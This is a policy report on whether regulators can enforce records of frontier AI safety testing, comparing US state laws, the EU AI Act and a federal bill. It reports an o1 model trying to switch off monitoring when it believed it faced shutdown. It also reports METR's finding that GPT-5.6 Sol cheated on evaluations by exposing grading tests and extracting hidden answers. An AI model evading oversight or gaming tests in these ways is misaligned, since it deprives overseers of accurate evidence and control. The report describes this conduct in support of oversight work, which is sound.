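# Mandatory Records of AI Safety Testing and Whether Regulators Can Enforce Them

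## What a safety-test record is and who relies on it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm or do it unprompted. A safety-test record is everything the company keeps about such a test: the version of the model, the tasks, the settings, the model's full output, the scores, and the decision managers made based on the results. In the United States, companies long made and shared these records mostly voluntarily. That began to change on 1 January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the act covers "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.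 Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

Once a law covers a safety test, an official who was not there has to establish from the record what happened, and has to be able to act if the company broke the rules.

### What developers test for

Most of this testing concerns cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives a fairly concrete list of what to test for in the first two. In cybersecurity, testers check whether the model can find a software flaw and exploit it to break in, write malware, trick people with phishing messages, or make copies of itself. In biology, they check whether it can identify which dangerous agents are easiest to obtain, explain how to synthesise one, or help to weaponise it. The biology tests measure how much the model improves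 on what a person could already do without AI, so the tester needs a baseline as well as a score.

When assessing the risk of losing control of a model, its inclinations matter as much as its skills. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of o1, an earlier OpenAI model. Testers led it to believe that people were monitoring it and that pursuing its goal would get it shut down, and in 5% of cases it tried to switch the monitoring off. The report also cites evidence that models can often detect a test, which means that a clean result may understate the danger. A score alone can't reveal that problem, but someone reading the transcript, the full text of what the model received and did during one run, might at least notice the model remarking that its situation looks artificial.

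### From a transcript to a regulator's file

In a test run, software called a harness gives the model tasks and tools and collects its answers. Each run produces a transcript, which a program or a person scores. Staff reduce the scores to a few figures, and specialists debate what the figures mean. Someone senior then compares the result with a threshold in the company's safety framework, its published rules for which risks it tests and what it does when a model crosses a threshold.

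OpenAI's statements about its Astra model in the summer of 2026 show the end of that process. On 7 August, while the model was still unreleased, the company published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had concluded the night before, from expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations, that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities under its safety framework. In *Path to Astra*, an update ahead of the launch, OpenAI said that only a group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions at first. By the release on 3 September, OpenAI had determined that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold (*Safety overview*, 2026). This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and devise ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. Anyone who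 wanted to trace why OpenAI's assessment changed within four weeks would need the test record.

The public gets a system card, a report that the developer issues with the model to summarise its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, describes pre-deployment evaluations, including those under the company's own safety framework. The card for the older Claude Opus 4.6 has a chapter on the release decision. The chapter covers repeated evaluations, the process for choosing a safety level, and conclusions on autonomy, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and on cyber risks. It also discusses the integrity of evaluations under time pressure.

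Regulators can receive even less detail. Under SB 53, developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The largest developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. In effect, these documents condense material that is already a summary. There are good reasons to omit some of the detail, because a full account of how a model might assist a weapons programme could itself assist one.

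### Logs, records, reports and audits

People use these four words loosely, and a good deal turns on the differences.

A log is a record of events that software writes automatically, such as a model opening a network connection at 10:42 and the connection failing at 10:43. A test record contains the logs and transcripts, along with information that software doesn't record automatically, such as why the team discarded a run, which safeguards were on, and who approved the release. Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers report evaluation results to governments along with the "underlying code and data", which is close to asking for the test record.

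A published report is the company's own selection from that record. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, complain that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, whether its conclusions generalize, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Reports also change after publication. In the changelog of the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI (2026) noted on 22 September that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions to an appendix. A week later it added another appendix, on a new product. OpenAI dated both changes openly and neither was improper, but a reader who wants to know which version of a test the release decision relied on needs the underlying record.

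Outsiders conduct audits, which Brundage and colleagues define as systematic examinations of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, meant to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. They distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures something. An audit may involve both. In practice, audits and evaluations are easy to confuse. An outside firm that a developer hires to run extra tests on a model has done another evaluation, not an audit, unless it also checks the company's claims and conduct.

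### Who relies on the record

The developer is the first to rely on a safety-test record, because its managers have to decide whether to release the model. Regulators and auditors come next. Brundage and colleagues expect business customers, government buyers and investors to rely on independent assessments when they cannot test a model themselves. They expect insurers, some of which now exclude AI-related harm altogether, to need these assessments too. Kolt and colleagues would add independent specialists in fields such as biosecurity, and rival developers, provided that those developers report as well. In a Carnegie Endowment survey in spring 2026, roughly three in four Californians said that government should require testing of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

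A company that meets a documentation rule can also gain regulatory standing, meaning a permission, a presumption that it complies with the law, or lighter scrutiny. California provided an example in September 2026. Its new laws on AI auditors do not require developers to obtain an audit, but under one of them an audit can help reduce a developer's liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. If two companies' models contribute to similar accidents, the company with a favourable audit may have an advantage in court, which gives its test results a financial value they did not have when only its engineers read them.

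### Five conditions for enforcement

A regulator can act on a safety test only if all of the following hold:

1. The developer recorded the test.
2. Nobody altered the record afterwards.
3. Someone outside the company can see it.
4. That person can check it.
5. A failure has consequences.

An imaginary cyber evaluation shows why each matters. A developer's safety framework bars general release of any model that breaks into a simulated company network in 20% or more of completed runs. Testers write forty tasks and run each one ten times. The model succeeds in 72 of the 400 runs, or 18%, and the company releases it. But in 45 of those runs the harness crashed before the model had made any progress, and the scoring program counted each crash as a failure. Without the crashed runs, the rate is 72 out of 355, or 20.3%, so the company has broken its own rule, perhaps without knowing it.

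Suppose first that the harness stored only "pass" or "fail" for each run. It then kept no record of the crashes, and nobody, including the company's own safety staff, can recover the true figure. If the company never ran a test, there are no results to record at all. Kolt and colleagues warned that a legal duty to disclose results might deter some developers from testing rigorously.

Now suppose the logs did record the crashes, but an engineer later reran the scoring and overwrote the old files, or an executive had the error messages deleted. Carelessness and fraud can leave the same file, consistent but wrong, and an inspector who opens it will see a result of 18% that looks valid.

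If the record survives intact but stays on the company's servers, outsiders have only the system card, which gives 18%. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically share non-public material with outsiders through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The other way outsiders can learn about the crashes is from an employee who knows about them and is willing to talk. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat whistleblower protection as a companion to outside evaluation.

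Access is not enough either, because an inspector with 400 transcripts but without the scoring code or the exact model cannot reproduce the result. Identifying the exact model can be difficult. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of a single model, with additional safeguards on Fable that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A low cybersecurity score for Fable would prove very little about Mythos, so a record of that test is nearly useless if it omits the configuration. The inspector also has to be competent. Kolt and colleagues want government recipients to have secure systems, technical skill, independence, and legal authority with the resources to use it. They concede that governments have yet to develop this "muscle".

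Finally, the inspector may find the crashes, correct the figure to 20.3% in a report, and see nothing happen. SB 53 does let the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish required documents, makes materially false statements about its compliance or fails to report incidents, according to the National Law Review. But lawyers could argue at length over whether 18% is a materially false statement when a scoring program produced it and nobody looked closely. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without robust third-party verification, the state may end up enforcing the act only in fairly egregious cases. Forty-five miscounted runs are not egregious, even though they decide whether the model goes on sale.

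A heavy penalty at the end of the process cannot make up for a gap near the beginning. The exception is a missing record that the law required, because a regulator can punish its absence without knowing what it would have shown.

### Where the demand came from

In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed that AI developers report near misses and dangers they had seen only in testing. Governments and researchers were already collecting reports of AI going wrong, but the AI Incident Database, which held more than 2,000, covered only tangible harm from systems already in use. Some of the group worked at Google DeepMind, which would itself have to report under the proposal. Commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models would go only to government, while findings about risks and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. An executive order from President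 Biden, since rescinded, already required developers to report the results of their adversarial testing, but Kolt and colleagues pointed out that it did not specify precisely what the reports had to contain. They thought a voluntary scheme could work as a start. For a compulsory one, they suggested sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, approved auditors to help detect it, and legal protection for companies that reported in good faith.

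California reached a similar position after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have made third-party audits mandatory. As Lawfare recounts, he then convened the working group behind the California Report. Published in June 2025, the report draws much of its argument from the tobacco and energy industries, where companies publicly played down dangers that their own research had confirmed. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to attribute the same motives to AI developers. They argue that disclosure by the party with the most to lose is "insufficient" without independent verification. Their remedy, which they call "trust but verify," is to rely on the developer's superior knowledge of its own technology while making sure that others can validate its claims. They endorsed no particular bill, but three weeks later Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill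 Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that he was rebuilding SB 53 on their approach.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen authors published on 10 November 2026, gives the fullest account of what the phrase has come to mean. It describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they hold much of the expertise, and government bodies verify their claims. The arrangement is also supposed to generate evidence for later laws, since acting early could entrench bad rules while waiting could leave people exposed. The account is sympathetic, as one would expect, because its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, and another of its authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led that report. New York and Illinois have since drawn on SB 53 for their own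 frameworks.

So far, people have trusted safety-test records more than they have verified them. California passed its disclosure law in 2025 and its rules for auditors a year later. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the two auditor bills, objecting to letting industry "simply grade its own homework". On 18 November 2026, Newsom released expert recommendations that the state itself set baseline standards and make independent testing compulsory, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

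## What current laws require developers to record, keep and publish

The three American state laws on frontier AI require large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of test results, and to keep any text they redact from those documents. None requires a developer to keep the evidence behind a safety test, so a company can legally delete its test transcripts the day after a release unless its own framework promised to keep them. New York's legislature passed a requirement to keep test records detailed enough to replicate the tests in June 2025, but an amendment removed it nine months later. The European Union has the most extensive requirements. Developers there must document their evaluations for the regulator, and those that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must also provide samples of the model's outputs.

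California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois's SB 315 start a year later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as following one core template. A pending federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, reuses much of their wording. The table compares the three laws and the bill with the EU's rules.

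| Law | Whom it covers | Test information the developer must write down | How long the developer must keep it | Who receives it | What the developer may withhold | What compliance brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the testing duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Framework with risk thresholds; summaries of risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' involvement | Redacted text: 5 years. Underlying test evidence: no duty | The public; the Office of Emergency Services gets summaries on internal use | Trade secrets; details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | A system card can serve as the report; an equivalent federal rule can replace the state's incident reporting |
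| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, with the framework "in detail" | As in California | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services gets summaries on internal use | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audit from 2028) | As in California | As in California, with summaries in machine-readable form | Redacted text: 5 years. Audit report: deployment plus 5 years. Underlying test evidence: no duty | The public; the auditor; the state emergency agency gets summaries on internal use and a redacted audit report | As in California | A system card can serve as the report; an equivalent federal law can replace the whole act |
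| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluation strategy, criteria, metrics and results; under the Code, a Model Report with sample outputs | Documentation: 10 years after market release | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where needed | From the AI Office, under the Code, only what national security law protects; from the public, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Signing the Code gives a recognised way to show compliance |
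| FRONTIER Act (bill, not law) | Three tiers, by computing power, revenue and AI spending | Framework for the upper two tiers; assessments and results in machine-readable form | Redacted text: at least 5 years. Audit report: deployment plus 5 years. Underlying test evidence: no duty | The public; an Under Secretary of Commerce gets unredacted copies | As in California, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" | No presumption of compliance in its transparency section |

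### What the states make companies publish

According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer below the revenue threshold must publish a "transparency report" with each new or substantially modified model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. None of these items concerns safety testing. A well-funded company with little revenue can therefore release a frontier model without publishing anything about how it tested the model, although it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

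Large developers have to add the risk-assessment summaries described in the previous section, plus a summary of any other steps they took under their framework. They can put this in a system card. They must also write, publish and comply with the framework, which covers ten subjects. Several of these concern testing: how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses models against them, how the results affect safeguards and the decision to deploy, and how the developer uses third parties.

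The company chooses the thresholds and the tests. Its transparency report summarises only the assessments it carried out under its framework, so if the framework requires little testing, the report will contain little. In the previous section's imaginary cyber evaluation, counting 45 crashed runs out of 400 as failures lowered the success rate from 20.3% to 18%. The company's report could say only that the model succeeded in 18% of runs across forty hacking tasks, that this was below the 20% threshold, and that no outsider took part. SB 53 doesn't set a level of detail that this summary would clearly fail to meet.

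State officials get almost no information that the public doesn't. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, but these cover only internal use. No provision requires developers to give the state a fuller account of the tests they ran before a public release than the one they publish.

New York's version is close to a copy, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* indicates by its title. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the amending text, does contain some differences that could matter in practice:

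- A large developer has to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework. California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The extra words give New York's attorney general a better argument against a framework made of generalities.
- The developer needs the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries.
- A new office within the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. SB 53 gives California's emergency office a much narrower power, to designate federal incident-reporting rules that can stand in for the state's own.

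As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds to the template a requirement that large developers provide their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but it doesn't define the format. If companies put their figures into a consistent structure, a researcher could automatically compare success rates across developers or notice that a number had changed between two versions of a report. The researcher still could not find the 45 crashed runs, because a summary that gives the rate as 18% can leave them out in any file format.

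From January 2027, Illinois requires large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners, but it does not require a framework until January 2028. The subsection on transparency reports has no start date of its own, but it covers only assessments that a company conducts under its framework, so a company without one in 2027 would have little to summarise.

### Redacted text and omitted text

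All three states have the same redaction rule. A developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

The five-year requirement applies only to information that the company redacted from a document it published, so it is not a general duty to keep test records. If the system card for the imaginary model gave the 18% success rate and the company blacked it out as a risk to public safety, the company would have to keep that figure. It would not have to keep the 400 transcripts, the error messages or the scoring program, because none of those were in the system card.

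The rule also makes it easier to omit a sensitive finding than to redact it. A developer that redacts a finding from its report must justify the redaction and preserve the original text. If it leaves the finding out of the summary instead, it has neither duty, and readers can't see that anything is missing. Every summary leaves things out, and only the ban on materially misleading statements limits what a developer may omit.

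No state official automatically receives the unredacted version. In Illinois, the auditor that a large developer must hire from 2028 may see it, along with other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor's report goes to the state with redactions, and if the emergency agency or the attorney general asks for access to it, the developer may still redact it on the usual grounds. The developer must keep the full text of the report throughout a frontier model's deployment and for five years afterwards, so it may have to keep an auditor's description of a test many years longer than the test record itself.

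A company can impose a stricter rule on itself. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, so one that promises in its framework to keep every transcript for five years would break the law by deleting any sooner. But the company could drop the promise if it published the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. None of the three laws requires approval for the change.

Developers have other reasons to keep evidence. All three states ban false statements but exempt those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer can show that it qualifies much more easily if it has kept its logs. American courts also expect companies to preserve relevant evidence once they anticipate a lawsuit. These reasons mostly affect companies that are careful or already in trouble. If a company suspects its raw results would embarrass it and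 nobody is investigating it yet, it has some reason to delete them early.

### The duty that New York passed and then removed

The RAISE bill of June 2025, as the National Law Review summarised it, would have required large developers to record the specific tests and results used in any assessment of a frontier model, with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the same duty but adds the qualification "when reasonably possible", and an earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate contains the clause in nearly the same words.

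An amendment removed that duty. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the whole original article with one that contains the framework, the transparency report, the redaction rule and incident reporting, but no requirement to record or retain tests in replicable detail.

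New York's original act was due to take effect ninety days after becoming law, which by a simple count was 19 March 2026. Eight days later, the governor signed the amendment that moved the date to 2027. On a literal reading, the state may therefore have had a replication duty for about a week.

The amendment also removed the attorney general's right to see the unredacted safety protocol on request, which appears in the National Law Review's summary of the June bill. Under the amended act the developer keeps the redacted text, but no clause in the new article entitles the state to see it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final act also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Unlike the earlier print of the bill, the new version provides for regular summaries of internal-use risks and an office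 with rulemaking power.

It also changed which companies have the heavier duties. The earlier version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, regardless of their revenue. The amended act uses California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, so a company that spends heavily on training but has little revenue can now fall outside the testing duties.

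The lost clause was worth less than its wording suggests, because repeating a test is different from checking its original result. An outsider would need the tasks, harness, settings, scoring program and model to repeat the imaginary cyber evaluation, but would need the 400 transcripts, or at least the outcome of each run, to check whether the original figure of 18% was right. A developer could have argued that it met the duty by keeping only the instructions and the final score.

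Repeating the test would probably have exposed the crashes, if the same harness failed in the same way, but it could not have shown whether the company broke its own rule. With 355 valid runs, chance alone would typically move the result by about two percentage points in either direction, so a second test might well come out at 19%. Only the original outputs show whether the model crossed 20% in the first test.

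The clause also gave no third party a right to run the test, and lawyers could have disputed the meaning of "reasonably possible". Still, it covered evidence that no published summary contained, and the company could not have avoided it by writing a shorter system card. If a developer could not later explain how it had tested a model, the missing record would itself have been a violation. Under the amended act, the attorney general would have to show that a published statement was materially false or misleading, possibly after the only evidence that could prove this no longer existed.

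New York's new office might be able to restore part of the duty by requiring developers to report details of their test methods and results directly to the state, since the act expressly allows it to consider additional reporting. It is less clear whether the office could also order companies to keep raw transcripts that they never report, because the act mentions reporting and publication but not storing test evidence. A developer could reasonably argue that lawmakers had considered such a duty and removed it.

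### What the European Union requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model (roughly, one that can perform a wide range of tasks) to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must include the testing process and the results of the model's evaluation. The provider must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. These duties apply whether or not the provider publishes a system card.

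Annex XI requires the documentation for models with "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable ones, to include a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, with the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, the documentation must also describe the measures for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Article 55 separately requires the providers of these models to conduct and document adversarial testing. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

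A detailed description is more than a summary, but it need not include the raw evidence. A provider could describe its forty hacking tasks, scoring rules and 18% result at length without including a single transcript. The Act also sets no general retention period for providers. However, Article 54 requires companies based outside the EU, including American developers, to appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy of the documentation available for ten years after the model goes on the market.

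The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a test record. Companies that sign it agree to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the EU market. The report must explain why the company thinks the risks are acceptable and include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. It must also explain how the company ran and scored the tests, how it drew out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare across versions and settings.

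Signatories also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They have to provide any other transcript that materially affects their understanding of a risk. The AI Office can later ask for a larger random sample.

This is the only arrangement in the table under which a regulator routinely sees what a model did in a test. Five samples drawn at random from the imaginary company's 400 runs would include at least one of the 45 crashes about 45% of the time, and somebody at the AI Office would have to recognise it as a crash. Fifty samples would be very likely to include at least one. The right to ask for more samples may therefore matter more than the initial five, but a company can hardly provide them if it has deleted the transcripts.

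The Code does not explicitly specify how long companies must keep those transcripts. Its ten-year retention rule covers documentation, including a detailed description of the evaluations and their results. Signatories also keep track of the main decisions in their risk assessment and retain information on serious incidents for at least five years. A company that kept its descriptions for ten years and its raw outputs for one year could plausibly claim to have followed the retention rules, but it would have trouble responding if the AI Office asked for more samples in the second year.

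Signatories give the AI Office their full Model Reports, except where national security law prevents it. They publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive information and details that would undermine their safeguards. In California, by contrast, every large developer must publish a summary, but no official automatically receives a fuller account of the tests behind a release.

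Signing the Code helps a provider show that it complies, but doesn't make it immune from enforcement. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice for this until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is an official technical standard. Meeting that standard would give a provider a presumption of conformity, which is stronger. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

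OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Annex XI of the AI Act applies to all five companies, but Meta is not bound by the commitment to provide sample outputs, which appears only in the Code.

### A federal bill with three tiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would apply similar duties nationally. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

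The bill's lowest tier covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A "large" frontier developer has also taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous 36 months. A "very large" one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. The "large" tier would include some companies that fall below the states' threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, such as a frontier developer that took in $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years.

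The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would require developers in every tier to publish a transparency report covering each catastrophic-risk assessment under their framework and its results. However, only the upper two tiers need a framework, so a smaller developer could comply with little to report. It is hard to tell how much detail the bill requires, because the list of contents includes information on each assessment, but the next paragraph refers to the same items as "summaries", which companies must provide in machine-readable form.

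Large developers would also have to pay for an annual compliance audit and send the government a summary of internal-use risks every three months, or on another schedule it accepts. Very large developers would need ongoing assessment by a licensed outside organisation.

The bill has stronger rules on redaction than the state laws. A developer that redacts part of a publication would have to send an unredacted copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and keep the redacted information for at least five years after publication. If it released a model confidentially for security reasons, it could postpone the public report if it sent the report to the Under Secretary first. An official could at least judge whether a redaction was justified. But a developer could still leave a finding out of both the published and unredacted versions.

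The bill's transparency section does not require developers to keep their raw test outputs. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and could use those requirements to make developers keep the outputs. The licensed organisations that assess very large developers would have a right to see unredacted materials and records, but could inspect only the transcripts that a company had chosen to keep.

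## What a record must contain before anyone can check a result

To check a safety test, an outsider has to recalculate the score from what the model did, then judge whether the score supports the company's claim about the model. A complete record makes the recalculation possible. It doesn't always show that the claim is true, because some claims go beyond what any behavioural test could establish, and many models can now distinguish a test from real use.

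The statement must also be precise enough to check. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts a rule from professional auditing. Before anyone reads the evidence, the claim must specify the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and how to decide whether the claim holds. The evidence can then support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. Zhao's rule is meant for AI agents already in use inside companies (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own), but it also suits safety tests.

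"Our model is safe to release" is too vague to check. "This version broke into the simulated network in fewer than 20% of completed runs" can be checked if the company decided beforehand which runs count as completed. In the hypothetical cyber evaluation, 45 of 400 runs crashed, and a record that marks those crashes shows that the claim is false. If the record stores only passes and failures, no one can tell whether the claim is true.

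### The parts of a checkable record

The closest thing to an agreed list comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from a group of nine countries and the EU. It covers automatically scored tests and mostly leaves tests of agents to other documents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, fill much of that gap after reading hundreds of agent logs. Between them, they suggest nearly all of the following:

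- The exact model version, its settings and the provider that ran it. Two providers can serve the same model with materially different abilities.
- The tasks, with the version of the test. An inspector needs them to judge whether the test measures the danger in question, and whether the model could have looked up the answers. In some hacking tests, agents found the answers in online blogs.
- The harness and tools, down to the version of the code. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks.
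- Whether safeguards were on. If the model refused to help and the scoring program counted each refusal as a failure, the low score reflects the safeguards, and someone who gets round them may find a much more capable model.
- The work that went into drawing out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. This includes the prompts and settings that testers tried and dropped.
- The number of attempts at each task, and how testers combined them into a score.
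- Full transcripts, including every response from the test environment.
- The scoring rule, with the grader's input and decision for each run. The grader is often another language model, and even simple scoring code can be wrong: a bug in one set of software tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- Every excluded run and the reason for excluding it, with labels that separate trial runs from final ones.
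- The decision that followed, who made it, and which results they had in front of them. Testing guides tend to leave this out, but Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, include release gates and override controls among the things internal auditors could review.

The number of attempts allowed per task can change a result substantially. The imaginary model succeeded in 18% of its runs. If the company counted a task as solved when any of ten attempts worked, and every task were equally hard, the model would solve about 86% of them. An attacker who can keep trying cares about the 86%. Both figures are legitimate, so if a framework sets a threshold of 20% without specifying whether it means 20% of runs or 20% of tasks solved within a set number of attempts, the company can choose after the test.

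Elicitation is harder to check, because a developer whose release depends on a low score has little reason to try hard to draw out the model's abilities. The International Network's guide suggests using 70–80% of the tasks to improve prompts and settings and keeping the rest unseen for the reported score. With forty tasks, that would leave only eight to twelve for the score, so testers may reasonably choose another split, but they should record it. The computing budget also matters in cyber tests. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that agents' performance kept rising as testers let them use ten, a hundred or more times as much text, so a score from a test with a small budget is weak evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do.

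Kirgis and colleagues also show that transcripts can reveal problems that scores alone cannot. They re-examined a test in which agents handle airline customers' requests, and found that the test had understated by nearly 50% how often leading agents succeed in five out of five attempts, because of errors and ambiguities in its tasks.

One run can involve thousands of steps, so evaluators increasingly use language models to search transcripts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports confirmed flaws found this way in widely used tests, including some that random manual reading would probably have missed. Accuracy varied with the test, the type of flaw and the model used for the search, so people still had to confirm the findings. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation describes using similar tools to find and fix cheating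 in its own evaluations in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. A regulator with a small staff could therefore probably handle a large record if the developer kept one.

### One model, three time horizons

In June, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

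METR detected cheating at a higher rate in the model than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed details of the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

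METR normally marks runs with cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long and most informative tasks then had no data. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

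Each rule has some merit. Marking cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the task as set, but it ignores the considerable skill a model shows when it builds an exploit to read a hidden test. Counting cheating as success credits the model with engineering it never did. Discarding the runs avoids both problems but loses much of the evidence about long tasks.

Suppose a developer's framework requires extra security for any model with a time horizon above 30 hours, and its report gives only the figure of 11.3 hours. A regulator could later hold the developer to its claim that the model is below the threshold, but couldn't tell from the report whether the claim is true. The same runs give 71 or 270 hours under other rules, and even the interval around 11.3 extends past 30. The regulator also couldn't safely compare the figure with another developer's, and wouldn't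 learn that the model cheats, which may matter more for safety than the time horizon does.

Publishing the scoring rule would help, but the regulator still couldn't tell how many runs the rule affected or whether the testers had caught all the cheating. Any cheating they missed would count as success and raise the estimate. With the transcripts but no rule, the regulator could calculate its own figures but not establish how the company had reached 11.3, or whether the company had switched rules since its previous model. The regulator needs both. Even then, it can't rule out that someone chose the rule after seeing the scores unless the company registered the rule in advance.

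Even then, the regulator would have only part of the reasoning. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Anyone retracing that judgement would need those scores too, so the record has to include what the decision-makers relied on.

### What tests of behaviour can support

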